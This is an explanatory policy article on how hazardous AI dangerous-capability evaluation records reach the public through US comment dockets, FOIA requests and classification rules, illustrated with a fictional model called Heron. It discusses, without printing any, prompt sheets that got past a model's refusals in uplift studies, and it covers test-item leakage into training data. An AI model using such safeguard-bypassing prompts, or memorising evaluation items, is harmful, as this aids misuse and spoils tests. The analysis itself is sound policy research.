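# Public records and hazardous AI evaluation findings: dockets, freedom of information, mandatory reports and the limits on disclosure

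## What a dangerous-capability evaluation records, and how records become public

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could materially help someone cause serious harm, or cause such harm itself. The harms are mostly attacks with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and attacks on computer systems. AI companies run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and outside contractors also run them. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Companies then publish some of the findings in a document called a model report, model card or system card.

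The evaluation record includes everything from the headline conclusion down to the model's raw answers, and can contain material that would help an attacker. It can also end up where the law favours disclosure: in the public file of a government consultation, in the records of an agency that must answer information requests, or in a safety report that a statute requires the company to publish. How serious a problem this is depends on which part of the record is involved.

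### An invented study

Evaluators use three main methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring key. In red-teaming, experts try to get the model to provide harmful help. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with the model and without it, and uplift is the difference. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) separates uplift in knowledge from uplift in practical skill, because someone who can describe a procedure may not be able to carry it out.

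Researchers seldom test the dangerous task itself and often use a harmless substitute, such as growing low-risk bacteria. They do this because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, running or publishing a study of AI help with weapons could breach national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.

Suppose a fictional company, Aldermoor, has trained a model called Heron. It recruits 120 adults with no laboratory experience and randomly assigns them to two groups of 60. One group has Heron and the internet, and the other has only the internet. Everyone gets two weeks in a teaching laboratory to complete harmless procedures that require some of the same skills as work with dangerous microbes. Aldermoor also tests Heron on its own with 80 written troubleshooting questions. Before starting, Aldermoor commits to stricter safeguards if Heron at least doubles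 the novices' success rate.

Of the 60 people who use Heron, 21 finish (35%), compared with 12 of the 60 who work without it (20%). The completion rate is 1.75 times as high with Heron, which is less than double, so Aldermoor announces that Heron is below its threshold. The record behind that announcement has five layers.

| Layer | What Aldermoor's record holds |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | Heron does not cross the threshold for biological uplift |
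| Scores | 35% against 20%; a ratio of 1.75, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.95 to 3.2; Heron's total on the written questions |
| Method | Who took part and for how long; which version of Heron they used, with which safeguards, prompts and tools |
| Test items | The task sheets, the 80 questions, the correct answers and the marking scheme |
| Transcripts | Every exchange between the 60 participants and Heron, and Heron's answers to the 80 questions |

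### What outsiders need, and what attackers could gain

Officials, customers and rival developers act on the conclusion. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue that governments need this evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little. They want developers to state which scores would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and whether they fixed those scores in advance. Developers should also state which actors a conclusion covers. Lone actors, organised groups, insiders and states gain different things from a model, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out, so readers can infer little about a team of trained microbiologists from Aldermoor's finding about novices.

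An attacker can learn from a verdict of "above the threshold" that a model is worth trying, but learns almost nothing from "below the threshold". Somebody choosing among a dozen models could use a set of published verdicts to pick one, and a verdict that also named the branch of biology would narrow the search further. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, addressed this problem in a March 2025 issue brief, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. It recommends publishing headline findings in general, but not one that confirms a specific new threat, and it warns against drawing attention to especially vulnerable models. The right treatment therefore depends on the result. But if companies publish good results in full and withhold bad ones, attackers can infer a bad result when nothing is published.

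Scores let a reader judge how well the evidence supports the conclusion. Aldermoor's interval includes both no effect and a tripling, so the study could not establish whether Heron crosses the line, and nobody could know this from the announcement. Real trials have the same problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, against 5 of the 76 with the internet alone. The difference was not significant, but so few people finished that, by the team's calculation, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. When the team pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

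Totals are of little use to an attacker, but a breakdown by task shows which steps the model can reliably help with and which require help from elsewhere. Hong and colleagues published their breakdown after an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security had weighed the risks and authorised publication.

Two sound studies can seem to disagree because their methods differ. In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported that novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without. That figure is a ratio of odds; accuracy was about 5% without a model and just over 17% with one. Their participants answered questions and wrote code at a computer, while Hong's worked at a laboratory bench. Both studies used models from 2025, so neither measures what current models can do.

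Smaller choices, such as the format of a test, can also hide improvement from readers who don't know about them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for its model o3 and the older o1. OpenAI had used an easier version in which the model picks one answer from a list. When the test's designers required the models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

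The sensitive part of the method is elicitation, meaning the prompts, software tools and extra training that evaluators use to get the best performance out of a model. Outsiders need these details to tell whether a model scored low because it is weak or because the evaluators made too little effort, but an attacker could use them to get more out of the same model. Experts disagree about how much to publish. The Frontier Model Forum would share the details only within trusted networks, though it acknowledges that many specialists want them public. Reed and colleagues looked at three of the most detailed model reports of spring 2025, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that none gave full elicitation details.

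They also found no example questions. One of the reports, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons too vaguely for a reader to tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. Publishing the questions and scoring key would settle this, but it would also reveal a lot, because a question shows what experts consider a real obstacle and the key gives the verified way around it.

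Publishing test items can also make a test less reliable. Once the items are online, they can enter the training data of later models, and a high score may then reflect memory rather than ability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined this in four publicly available models on 20 ordinary benchmarks. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out 96% of the problems in a well-known programming test, along with the reference solutions, although none of that text was in its input. Counting every leaked item as wrong cut the model's average from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last. Published items can also affect studies with human participants. Some of Zhang's participants found questions from one benchmark posted in full online, and the team stopped collecting data on it early.

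If a dangerous-capability test leaks, a low score still suggests that the model lacks the ability, but a high score becomes ambiguous because the model may have memorised the answers. A developer could then dismiss the very result that ought to trigger action. As a compromise, McCaslin and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum both settle on publishing one sample question, with the hazardous words blacked out, and keeping the rest private.

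Transcripts show why a model got the score it did. Hong and colleagues learned from their transcripts that the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for one task but frequently recommended the wrong materials for another. Model outputs can also show whether a model was unable to answer or refused to. On one benchmark, Zhang and colleagues scored a model's refusal as zero, the same as a hopeless answer, although the two mean very different things for safety because someone may find a way around a refusal.

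This layer is the most useful to an attacker. Aldermoor's transcripts contain the phrasings that got past Heron's safeguards, along with Heron's responses. Much of that output will be wrong, which makes the transcripts a poor guide on their own, but a reader who also has the list of who succeeded, or the scoring key, can pick out the parts that work. Because layers that are fairly safe on their own can be dangerous in combination, a decision to release one has to take account of what is already public.

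The layers that would best let an outsider check Aldermoor's announcement are mostly the least safe to publish. McCaslin and colleagues propose that an independent body read the sensitive parts and vouch for them in the public report.

### Hazard, secrecy and embarrassment

The danger is usually called an information hazard, which the philosopher Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of his types closely fit the evaluation record. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and could include Aldermoor's scoring key and transcripts. An idea hazard comes from a general approach that is enough for a capable reader to work out the rest, such as an effective way of eliciting dangerous help. An attention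 hazard comes from drawing attention to something, even if it is already public. Zhang and colleagues classed their own headline result as an attention hazard but published it in aggregate and without operational detail, arguing that concealing it would hold back work on safeguards.

Bostrom also observes that clumsy suppression tends to backfire, because an adversary who notices that something is being hidden may infer that it is valuable. A blacked-out paragraph can prompt this inference.

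His typology is very broad. It counts a firm's loss of intellectual property as an information hazard, and embarrassment as another. Discussions of AI evaluation usually need a narrower sense, in which the harm falls on the public through someone's misuse of the information. Three other grounds for secrecy then stand apart from it:

- **Trade secrecy** protects information that is commercially valuable because competitors lack it. The software Aldermoor built to run its tests cheaply may be worth a lot to a rival and nothing to a terrorist.
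- **Classification** is a status that a government gives to information in order to protect national security. It restricts who may see the material, whether or not an outsider would judge it dangerous. A hazardous transcript on a company's server may well be unclassified.
- **Embarrassment** is harm to reputation. If Aldermoor's graders marked a fifth of the answers wrongly, publishing that fact would help no attacker.

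In practice, these grounds are cited together. The Frontier Model Forum lists misuse, proprietary concerns and attention hazards in one sentence when it explains why details of training data should stay private. All three may be real, but they protect different people and expire at different times. A hazard may end when the developer fixes the weakness, while a trade secret keeps its value until a competitor catches up. A reader who sees a blank paragraph cannot tell why the text was withheld, and the reason outsiders most want to rule out is embarrassment. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

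Even withholding records to avoid embarrassment can have a benefit. Bostrom cites a study which found that publishing detailed transcripts of US Federal Reserve policy meetings seemed to stifle dissent. Evaluators who expect every internal doubt to be published may likewise write fewer of them down.

### Three routes to the public

Aldermoor's record can become public through voluntary release, a leak or one of three legal routes. The first is the docket, the public file of notices, evidence and comments that an agency keeps for a proposed rule or guideline. The second is a request under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for a federal agency's records, subject to nine exemptions. The third is a mandated report, which a statute requires a frontier developer (roughly, a company training the most capable models) to publish.

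In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing centre (later renamed CAISI, and CAISSI in 2026), invited comments on a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of voluntary guidelines. The Institute recommended that developers publish regular transparency reports, with as much detail about their evaluations as they could disclose without creating risks to public safety. The front page warned that all comments were subject to release under FOIA, so a company that included its own test results in a comment on this recommendation would have exposed them to release.

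Different disclosure rules can apply to a single line of Aldermoor's record, such as the prompt that drew the strongest performance from Heron. While the prompt is only in the company's own files, FOIA does not cover it, and the public has a claim to it only if a reporting statute covers that kind of detail. If Aldermoor includes it in a comment on a draft guideline, the company has offered the text for a public purpose, and the agency's practice for posting comments applies. If Aldermoor instead gives the prompt to CAISI in confidence so that government testers can repeat the study, it may become an agency record that a journalist can request, and officials must find an exemption if they want to refuse. If an official lawfully classifies the prompt, other rules apply.

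The wording and the danger are the same in each case, but the legal rules depend first on who holds the record and why, and only then on the hazard. For each route, we therefore need to know what the holder may withhold and who reviews that decision.

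## Public comment dockets

US federal agencies write most of the country's detailed regulations, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires them to consult the public first. This process, called notice and comment, produces a docket that anyone can read. It works only if critics can see the agency's evidence, but the Act has no specific provision for evidence that is dangerous to publish.

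### From notice to court review

An agency starts a rulemaking by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. The notice cites the agency's legal authority and sets out the proposed rule or the issues it will cover. Members of the public then often have 30 to 60 days to submit data, views and arguments, mostly through regulations.gov. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires agencies to put these submissions online "to the extent practicable", which leaves officials some room to withhold a comment.

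The agency must consider the relevant comments and answer the significant ones, but it doesn't have to do what most commenters want. If a manufacturer argues, for example, that the agency measured emissions at an unrepresentative plant, the agency has to explain why the plant was representative enough or change the rule. The agency then publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, usually at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

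People harmed by the rule can challenge it in federal court. Judges ask whether the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious" based on the record the agency had when it decided, and they don't redo the science. The agency can't defend the rule in court with new evidence, so it has to put whatever it wants to rely on in the record before it decides.

These requirements apply to rules with the force of law. When an agency issues a request for information, it is only gathering advice, so it does not have to respond to comments, and there is no final decision to challenge. The agency also has few duties when it issues voluntary guidelines, because a developer can ignore them without breaking the law. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department body that has no power to regulate AI developers, has used requests for information and voluntary guidelines in its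 work on AI. NIST therefore largely decides how to handle the comments it receives when it consults on how to test AI models.

### NIST's request on chemical and biological models

The clearest example of a docket that invites hazardous information is *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*, a request for information that the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, issued on 4 October 2024 under docket number 240920-0247. It concerned models that analyse or design molecules and genetic sequences, such as protein design tools and automated laboratory platforms. The Institute asked how to test these models for dangerous capabilities and how to prevent misuse. It also asked which types of dataset might pose the greatest risk if used to train a model further, and a thorough answer to that question would tell an attacker what to look for.

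NIST asked for information "as specifically as possible" and encouraged concrete examples and case studies. Commenters had to attach copies of any data they relied on that were not widely published. NIST would post every relevant comment on regulations.gov and its own site "without change or redaction". It did not accept comments by post, fax or email, so a laboratory with a worrying result had no confidential way to submit it.

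The notice advised commenters to leave out anything they did not want posted, such as personal or confidential business information. Leaving out that information protects commenters or their customers. These examples would not prompt a biologist to consider whether an attachment could help someone make a weapon, although the same notice warned that the models might help someone design more virulent pathogens. The posting terms were probably standard wording for NIST consultations.

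Three of the responses show how specific commenters were willing to be. The most detailed, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024), named benchmarks and described a published test of ESM3, a model that generates proteins. ESM3's developers had compared two versions, one trained without sequences resembling potentially concerning viral proteins. That version was worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but the omission did not unduly harm its performance on other proteins. The Center proposed turning this method into a standard safety test, using 217 experimental datasets already in a public collection.

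The Center also urged evaluators not to release detailed results to the public, because a test that elicited dangerous behaviour from a biological model might produce a previously unknown harmful design. Developers, agencies and trusted evaluators could share such results on a secure platform. The Center acknowledged that earlier US oversight of risky pathogen research had drawn criticism for hiding the risk assessments and the names of the assessors. As a compromise, it proposed publishing part of the information and giving some outside experts secure access to the rest.

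*Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), from EBRC, a partnership of engineering biologists, was more general. EBRC warned that evaluation results could show people how to get past a model's safeguards, and it wanted controls on access to detailed methods, test sets and results. It argued that red-teamers should give developers time to fix a weakness before sharing it widely. It also considered capability thresholds difficult to set, because vague ones are of little use to testers but a very precise one can itself point to a dangerous capability. Its most pointed example was Evo, a model of genomes. Evo's developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, but researchers were able to train the published model on such viruses within weeks. Readers of the docket could learn from this example that the safeguard was removable, but not how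 to remove it.

*RFI Response* (Batalis and Venkatram, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, drew on published studies and offered no unpublished test data. Batalis and Venkatram argued that the physics of protein stability is the same for research proteins, medicines and toxins, so a model that can optimise the first two can also optimise the third. An ordinary performance score, such as a company might advertise, is then also some indication of how useful the model would be to an attacker. This complicates any attempt to screen comments for danger, because a search for words such as "toxin" would miss such a score.

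In their answers on how to test models, all three organisations relied on published studies and general advice. This is only mildly reassuring about the docket as a whole, because none of the three trains frontier models, and they probably had few hazardous results to give, while developers hold many more. Relying on this material made the responses safer but less useful to NIST, which had asked for unpublished evidence and, on this subject, received mostly recommendations and summaries of the literature.

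### Later consultations

NIST has since handled comments in several ways.

| Consultation | How to comment | What NIST said about publication |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological models, October to December 2024 | regulations.gov only | It would post everything unaltered |
| AI 800-1, second draft, on misuse risk, January to March 2025 | Email or regulations.gov | All comments were subject to release under FOIA |
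| Drafts on protecting sensitive unclassified information, September to November 2025 | Email | It would post all comments with contact details redacted |
| AI 800-2, draft on benchmark tests, January to March 2026 | Email | It did not plan to publish feedback, but emails and attachments might be subject to disclosure |

NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) let commenters on AI 800-1, the misuse guidelines of January 2025, submit by email or through a docket on regulations.gov. A warning about FOIA is milder than a promise to post every comment, because someone has to request the comment and officials can consider whether an exemption applies. But the draft had separate appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, so the most useful comments were again likely to contain sensitive detail. The U.S. AI Safety Institute noted in the draft that knowledge about chemical and biological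 weapons "may be closely guarded", and that government agencies could study sensitive misuse risks in classified settings.

The drafts on unclassified information show that NIST can edit comments before posting them. NIST (2025) promised to remove contact details, which a clerk can do in a few minutes, but removing a hazardous prompt requires someone who can recognise one.

The testing centre, by then called CAISI, went furthest towards privacy with AI 800-2. Under the terms in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, no comments would go online automatically. This greatly reduces the chance of accidental disclosure, but outsiders see only the comments that people choose to publish themselves. Researchers at Princeton University posted theirs on a university site, arguing that evaluators should measure a model's reliability as well as its accuracy. Outsiders would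 need a FOIA request to learn whether other commenters agreed, or whether developers pressed CAISI to weaken the draft.

The latest consultation is about uplift studies themselves. The centre, now CAISSI, announced it on 24 November 2026 in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the current administration's term for AI. NIST is accepting comments on the draft, SP 2400-801, for 90 days, until 22 February 2027.

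People who have run such studies are best placed to improve this draft, but some of their evidence would be dangerous in a public file. Aldermoor, the fictional developer of Heron, could safely tell CAISSI that its groups were too small, how many participants dropped out, or how much the graders disagreed. It could not safely include the transcripts or a breakdown of results by laboratory step. Much of the evidence needed for a guideline on study design is safe to publish, so CAISSI would lose fairly little useful evidence by giving commenters clear instructions on what to leave out.

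### The duty to show the evidence

A binding rule is harder because the agency has to disclose the technical basis of its decision. This duty comes mainly from decisions of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to regulations.

In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), cement manufacturers challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) limit on dust from new plants. EPA had based the limit partly on tests at existing plants, but the manufacturers received the test details only after the agency had set the limit. They objected to the methods, and EPA did not properly answer their objections. The court held that an agency may not base a rule on data that "to a critical degree, is known only to the agency", and sent the matter back to EPA. EPA answered the criticisms and kept its limit, which the court upheld in 1975.

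In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had approved rules for internet access over power lines, which can interfere with amateur radio. It relied on studies by its own staff but released them only after it had adopted the rules, with parts blacked out. One heading left visible referred to new information arguing for caution. The FCC said the missing passages were internal opinions on which it had not relied. The court replied that an agency cannot pick out the helpful parts of a study and conceal the rest, since the hidden parts may reveal weaknesses in the data.

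The court left the rules in force while the FCC released the missing material and invited comments. In 2011 the FCC largely reaffirmed its approach. Nobody had argued that the redacted lines were dangerous, so the judges did not have to decide whether danger would have justified redacting them.

The doctrine is also less secure than its age suggests. Brett Kavanaugh, then a D.C. Circuit judge and now a Supreme Court justice, wrote separately in the radio case that the duty has no basis in the text of the Administrative Procedure Act. He thought it hard to reconcile with *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC* (1978), in which the Supreme Court told lower courts not to impose procedures that the Act does not contain. Lower courts still apply the doctrine, though, so an agency would be taking a risk if it planned on the doctrine disappearing.

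### A rule that rests on Heron

Suppose Congress gives an agency the power to set conditions for releasing AI models. The agency proposes to bar companies from offering a model for free download if it at least doubles novices' success rate in harmless laboratory tasks. Its main evidence is a larger government version of Aldermoor's study, with 150 people in each group. Of those who use Heron, 60 (40%) finish, compared with 24 (16%) of those who have only the internet. The success rate is 2.5 times as high with Heron (95% confidence interval about 1.65 to 3.8).

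Aldermoor's own study had found a ratio of only 1.75. The agency said the difference arose mostly because its testers gave participants a sheet of prompts that reliably got past Heron's refusals.

The agency can publish the conclusion, the scores and most of the method without much danger. It will want to keep the prompt sheet secret, but Aldermoor needs to know about the sheet to contest the rule. The ratio of 2.5 is a fair warning if ordinary novices could have assembled the sheet from tips on public forums, but the study is weak evidence about novices if a team of specialists spent three months writing it. Blacking out the sheet while relying on the ratio would closely resemble what the FCC did. A challenger also has to show that the omission caused some harm, usually by showing that it would have had a useful comment to make, and Aldermoor could easily do that.

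The tasks are harmless, so publishing the task sheets may be acceptable. But critics need to know why success in the tasks predicts success in dangerous work, and a full explanation would identify the difficult steps in making a weapon and the task that stands in for each one.

Transcripts may be easier to protect, depending on who holds them. The D.C. Circuit held in *American Trucking Associations v. EPA* (2002) that EPA could rely on published health studies without obtaining and publishing the raw data behind them. An agency that cited an outside team's paper might therefore never need to hold the transcripts. This gives officials a reason to prefer published research, but that research may not support the rule. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from the models of 2025. An agency that kept stronger evidence about current models confidential would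 have to defend its rule with these older, weaker findings.

The usual remedy, late disclosure, also fits badly. In both the cement case and the radio case, the agency lost, disclosed what it had withheld, took more comments and ended up with much the same rule. Disclosing the material late cured the fault and did no damage. An agency with a hazardous prompt sheet cannot repair its record this way, because the court would be satisfied only by the disclosure the agency was trying to avoid. It would have to find other evidence, withdraw the rule, or persuade the court to accept less than full disclosure.

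### Keeping hazardous material out of the file

An agency could let commenters submit hazardous findings in a confidential annex. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, already lets commenters file a confidential version for officials and a redacted version for the public, in order to protect business secrets. A university that found a dangerous capability in someone else's model might have no business secret to claim, so an agency would need to add public danger as a ground for confidentiality and make sure the law allowed it to keep the findings confidential.

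Agencies can also put sensitive parts of a rule's basis in a restricted annex. In 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission completed a rule on the attacks that nuclear plants must be able to repel. The public text described the attackers in general terms, while restricted documents detailed their assumed numbers and weapons. Critics could not argue that the assumed number of attackers was too low, because they did not know it, but they could still argue that the rule should cover attacks by aircraft. They took that argument to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which upheld the rule in 2009.

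An AI rule with an annex would have the same limits. The public could debate whether a doubling of success is the right threshold, but not whether the prompt sheet was realistic. Judges can read secret evidence in private, as the D.C. Circuit did with classified material in *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), a case about pilots whose licences the government had revoked on security grounds, but they then have to assess technical work without hearing from an opponent who has seen it. A court could reduce this problem by letting Aldermoor's lawyers and an approved expert read the annex under a secrecy order. Smaller developers and academics, whom the rule might affect just as much, would probably still be unable to read it.

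A good public summary can convey some of the information withheld in an annex. The useful fact about the prompt sheet is how hard it was to produce, and the agency could disclose that without printing any prompts. It might say, for example, that two testers with no biology training wrote the sheet in nine hours using only techniques they found online. An independent reviewer could verify this statement against the sheet, and critics could then argue about whether nine hours is a realistic effort for an attacker. They would still have to trust the reviewer, and a court that read the radio case strictly might find the summary insufficient. The agency's position would be strongest if it had actually based its decision on facts in the summary, and weakest if the decisive fact appeared only in the annex.

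Agencies can issue some rules without first seeking public comment. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules to the extent that they involve a military or foreign affairs function, and Congress has separately exempted export controls from both notice and comment and the Act's provisions on court review. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security used the export control exemption to restrict exports of advanced chips and of the weights, or trained parameters, of the most capable closed AI models. It invited comments only after publishing the rule, and announced four months later that it would rescind the rule.

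A domestic safety rule would fit the military exception poorly. In *Independent Guard Association of Nevada v. O'Leary* (1995), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply the exception to civilian contract guards at the government's nuclear test site. If guarding a nuclear test site doesn't automatically count as a military function, testing a commercial chatbot for biological risk probably doesn't either. Where the exception does apply, the public may have no chance to comment at all, even if most of the evidence is harmless.

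An agency may also skip prior notice for "good cause", when consultation would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Courts interpret this exception narrowly but accept real emergencies. In *Jifry* the D.C. Circuit allowed the government to issue its rules on pilots without prior comment because a delay might have left aircraft exposed to attack. An AI agency could make a similar case if it learned that a model already available for download gave reliable help with a weapon. The exception addresses urgency, though, and a hazardous transcript may remain hazardous for years after the emergency. If the rule is challenged in court, the agency must still defend it on a record that includes the transcript. Inviting comments after the rule takes effect restores some participation, but by then companies have begun to comply and officials have a decision to defend.

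For requests and voluntary guidelines, it is better to screen comments before posting them. Agencies that use regulations.gov can already withhold submissions that contain, for instance, private information or abuse. NIST would have to add a check for hazardous content, and preferably also a warning and a confidential contact whom people could ask before sending anything. The 2024 notice gave an address for questions but did not mention this use.

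Screening requires reviewers who know enough biology or computer security to spot a problem, and who know what else is public. It also delays posting, which matters when commenters want to answer one another before a deadline. Officials could also use the power to withhold dangerous comments to suppress criticism of themselves. Posting the rest of a redacted comment, along with its author's name and the broad reason for the redaction, makes such abuse easier to detect, but it also lets attackers learn whose files are worth stealing. For particularly sensitive submissions, it might be better for the agency to report only how many it withheld.

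Screening is also limited in binding rulemaking, because an agency that relies on a withheld comment has the same duty to disclose it as it has for its own studies. An agency that ignores the comment to avoid disclosure may overlook the best evidence available. NIST does not face this problem in its voluntary work, so it could screen comments on SP 2400-801 with little legal risk. But the original submissions would remain in the government's files, where anyone could request them under FOIA.

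## Freedom of information requests for evaluation records

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), in force since 1967, does not require people to give a reason for requesting records. Its nine exemptions protect classified information, business secrets, personal privacy and maps of oil wells, among other things, but none protects information simply because it is dangerous. Officials who want to withhold a prompt that gets weapons advice from an AI model must therefore rely on an exemption that Congress wrote for another purpose.

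Suppose CAISI has tested Heron before its launch, and a journalist asks for the evaluation report and all its annexes. The file contains Aldermoor's report on its trial with 120 novices and the prompt that drew the strongest answers from Heron. CAISI has added transcripts and scores from its own run of the 80 written questions, and a memo in which two of its scientists advise their director to ask Aldermoor for a delay.

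### Whose records they are

FOIA applies only to agency records. In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the Supreme Court held that for a document to count as one, the agency must have created or obtained it and must control it when the request arrives. CAISI wrote the memo and produced the transcripts, so those clearly qualify. Aldermoor's report and prompt probably do too. To decide whether an agency controls a document, judges consider whether the author meant to keep control of it, whether officials could use and dispose of it freely, how far they relied on it, and whether they filed it with the agency's other papers. An agreement to return Aldermoor's material after the test would help the company argue that the material isn't an agency record, but less so if CAISI had based its conclusions on it.

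People usually cannot use freedom of information requests to get records that stay with a private body. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of doctors wanted the raw data from a government-funded diabetes study. The government had never used its right to obtain the data, and the Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records.

An agency could therefore test a model without collecting hazardous files. NIST has announced that CAISI will run evaluations with software from OpenMined, a non-profit whose tools let researchers analyse data without copying it. If CAISI's testers questioned Heron on Aldermoor's machines and took only the scores, the journalist could not get the transcripts from the government. But CAISI could not recheck the scores later without Aldermoor's cooperation.

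CAISI has 20 working days to decide on the request, or 30 in unusual circumstances, but agencies often take much longer. The government's backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and a simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. Aldermoor might have replaced Heron by the time the journalist got an answer.

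### Explosives, dams and danger to life

For thirty years, agencies had something close to a general exemption for dangerous information. Exemption 2 covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". In 1981 the D.C. Circuit interpreted this to include internal documents that would help people get around the law, and agencies then used it to withhold security plans and vulnerability assessments.

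Glen Milner asked the Navy for maps and data showing how far an explosion at an ammunition depot in the Puget Sound area of Washington State would reach. The Navy refused because the maps could help an attacker. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that Exemption 2 covers only matters such as hiring, pay and discipline. The majority accepted that the Navy's concern was serious, but said the Navy would have to rely on other exemptions or ask Congress for a new one. A scoring key for an AI evaluation on biological weapons is the kind of record that agencies withheld under Exemption 2 before the ruling.

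Another exemption, 7(F), addresses danger directly. It covers records compiled for law enforcement purposes if their release could reasonably be expected to endanger anyone's life or physical safety. Agencies have used it to withhold maps of the land that would flood if a dam failed. A federal court in Utah accepted this use in 2003 for the Hoover and Glen Canyon dams, and the D.C. Circuit accepted it in 2014 for two dams on the Rio Grande, in a case brought by Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility. As with Milner's maps, the people most at risk from the hazard also had a good reason to want the information.

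Courts have disagreed about how specific the danger must be. In 2008 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ordered the release of photographs of detainees because the government could not identify any particular person they would endanger. Congress then passed a law to keep the photographs secret, and the Supreme Court set the decision aside. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit held that an agency need not identify the potential victims. That ruling would help CAISI, which would struggle to identify the people an attacker using Heron might harm.

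CAISI would find it harder to meet the condition that the records were compiled for law enforcement. In the Rio Grande case, the D.C. Circuit interpreted law enforcement to include preventing attacks and maintaining security, but the agency there was responsible for protecting its dams. CAISI has no comparable duty to police the people who use Heron. Its claim would be stronger if it had passed the transcripts to the FBI for an investigation, because the Supreme Court has held that records created for another purpose can qualify once officials compile them for law enforcement. Exemption 7(F) seems unlikely to cover a standards agency's ordinary research files.

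### The closest real case

No court appears to have ruled on a request for CAISI's evaluation results. In *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*, Feathers asked NIST for papers from the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that worked with CAISI. The most revealing dispute so far is about the rules for testing.

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government would review AI models before release. On 7 August the non-profit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the legal basis. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) also asked for any part of a record that the agencies could safely separate from the rest. Ten days later the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days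 because of limited resources, according to a declaration Protect Democracy (2026) filed in court.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. The group stated in its *Complaint* (2026) that it was not seeking the classified benchmarks. Neither NIST nor CAISI was a defendant. By mid-September, the government had produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing in them except redactions and the names of two officials.

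The group then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government told it that 30 further records, 60 pages in all, were entirely exempt. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list of withheld documents:

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
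| 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government combined several exemptions, so it did not have to argue that danger alone justified withholding the records. CAISI would probably do the same with the Heron file.

### Can the government classify a company's findings?

Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified. To classify information under Executive Order 13526 (2009), an official with classification authority must be able to identify the damage to national security that disclosure could cause. The information must also fall within one of the order's listed subjects, which include weapons of mass destruction and scientific matters related to national security. Much of the Heron file could therefore qualify.

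The information must also belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. CAISI's own transcripts meet this condition, but Aldermoor's trial results may not. The order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information. If Aldermoor can send the same report to a customer without asking anyone, the government has a copy but doesn't control the findings. A testing agreement that let CAISI veto publication would strengthen the government's claim to control the findings. The government could more easily classify its own analysis, such as a conclusion about which terrorist group could use Heron.

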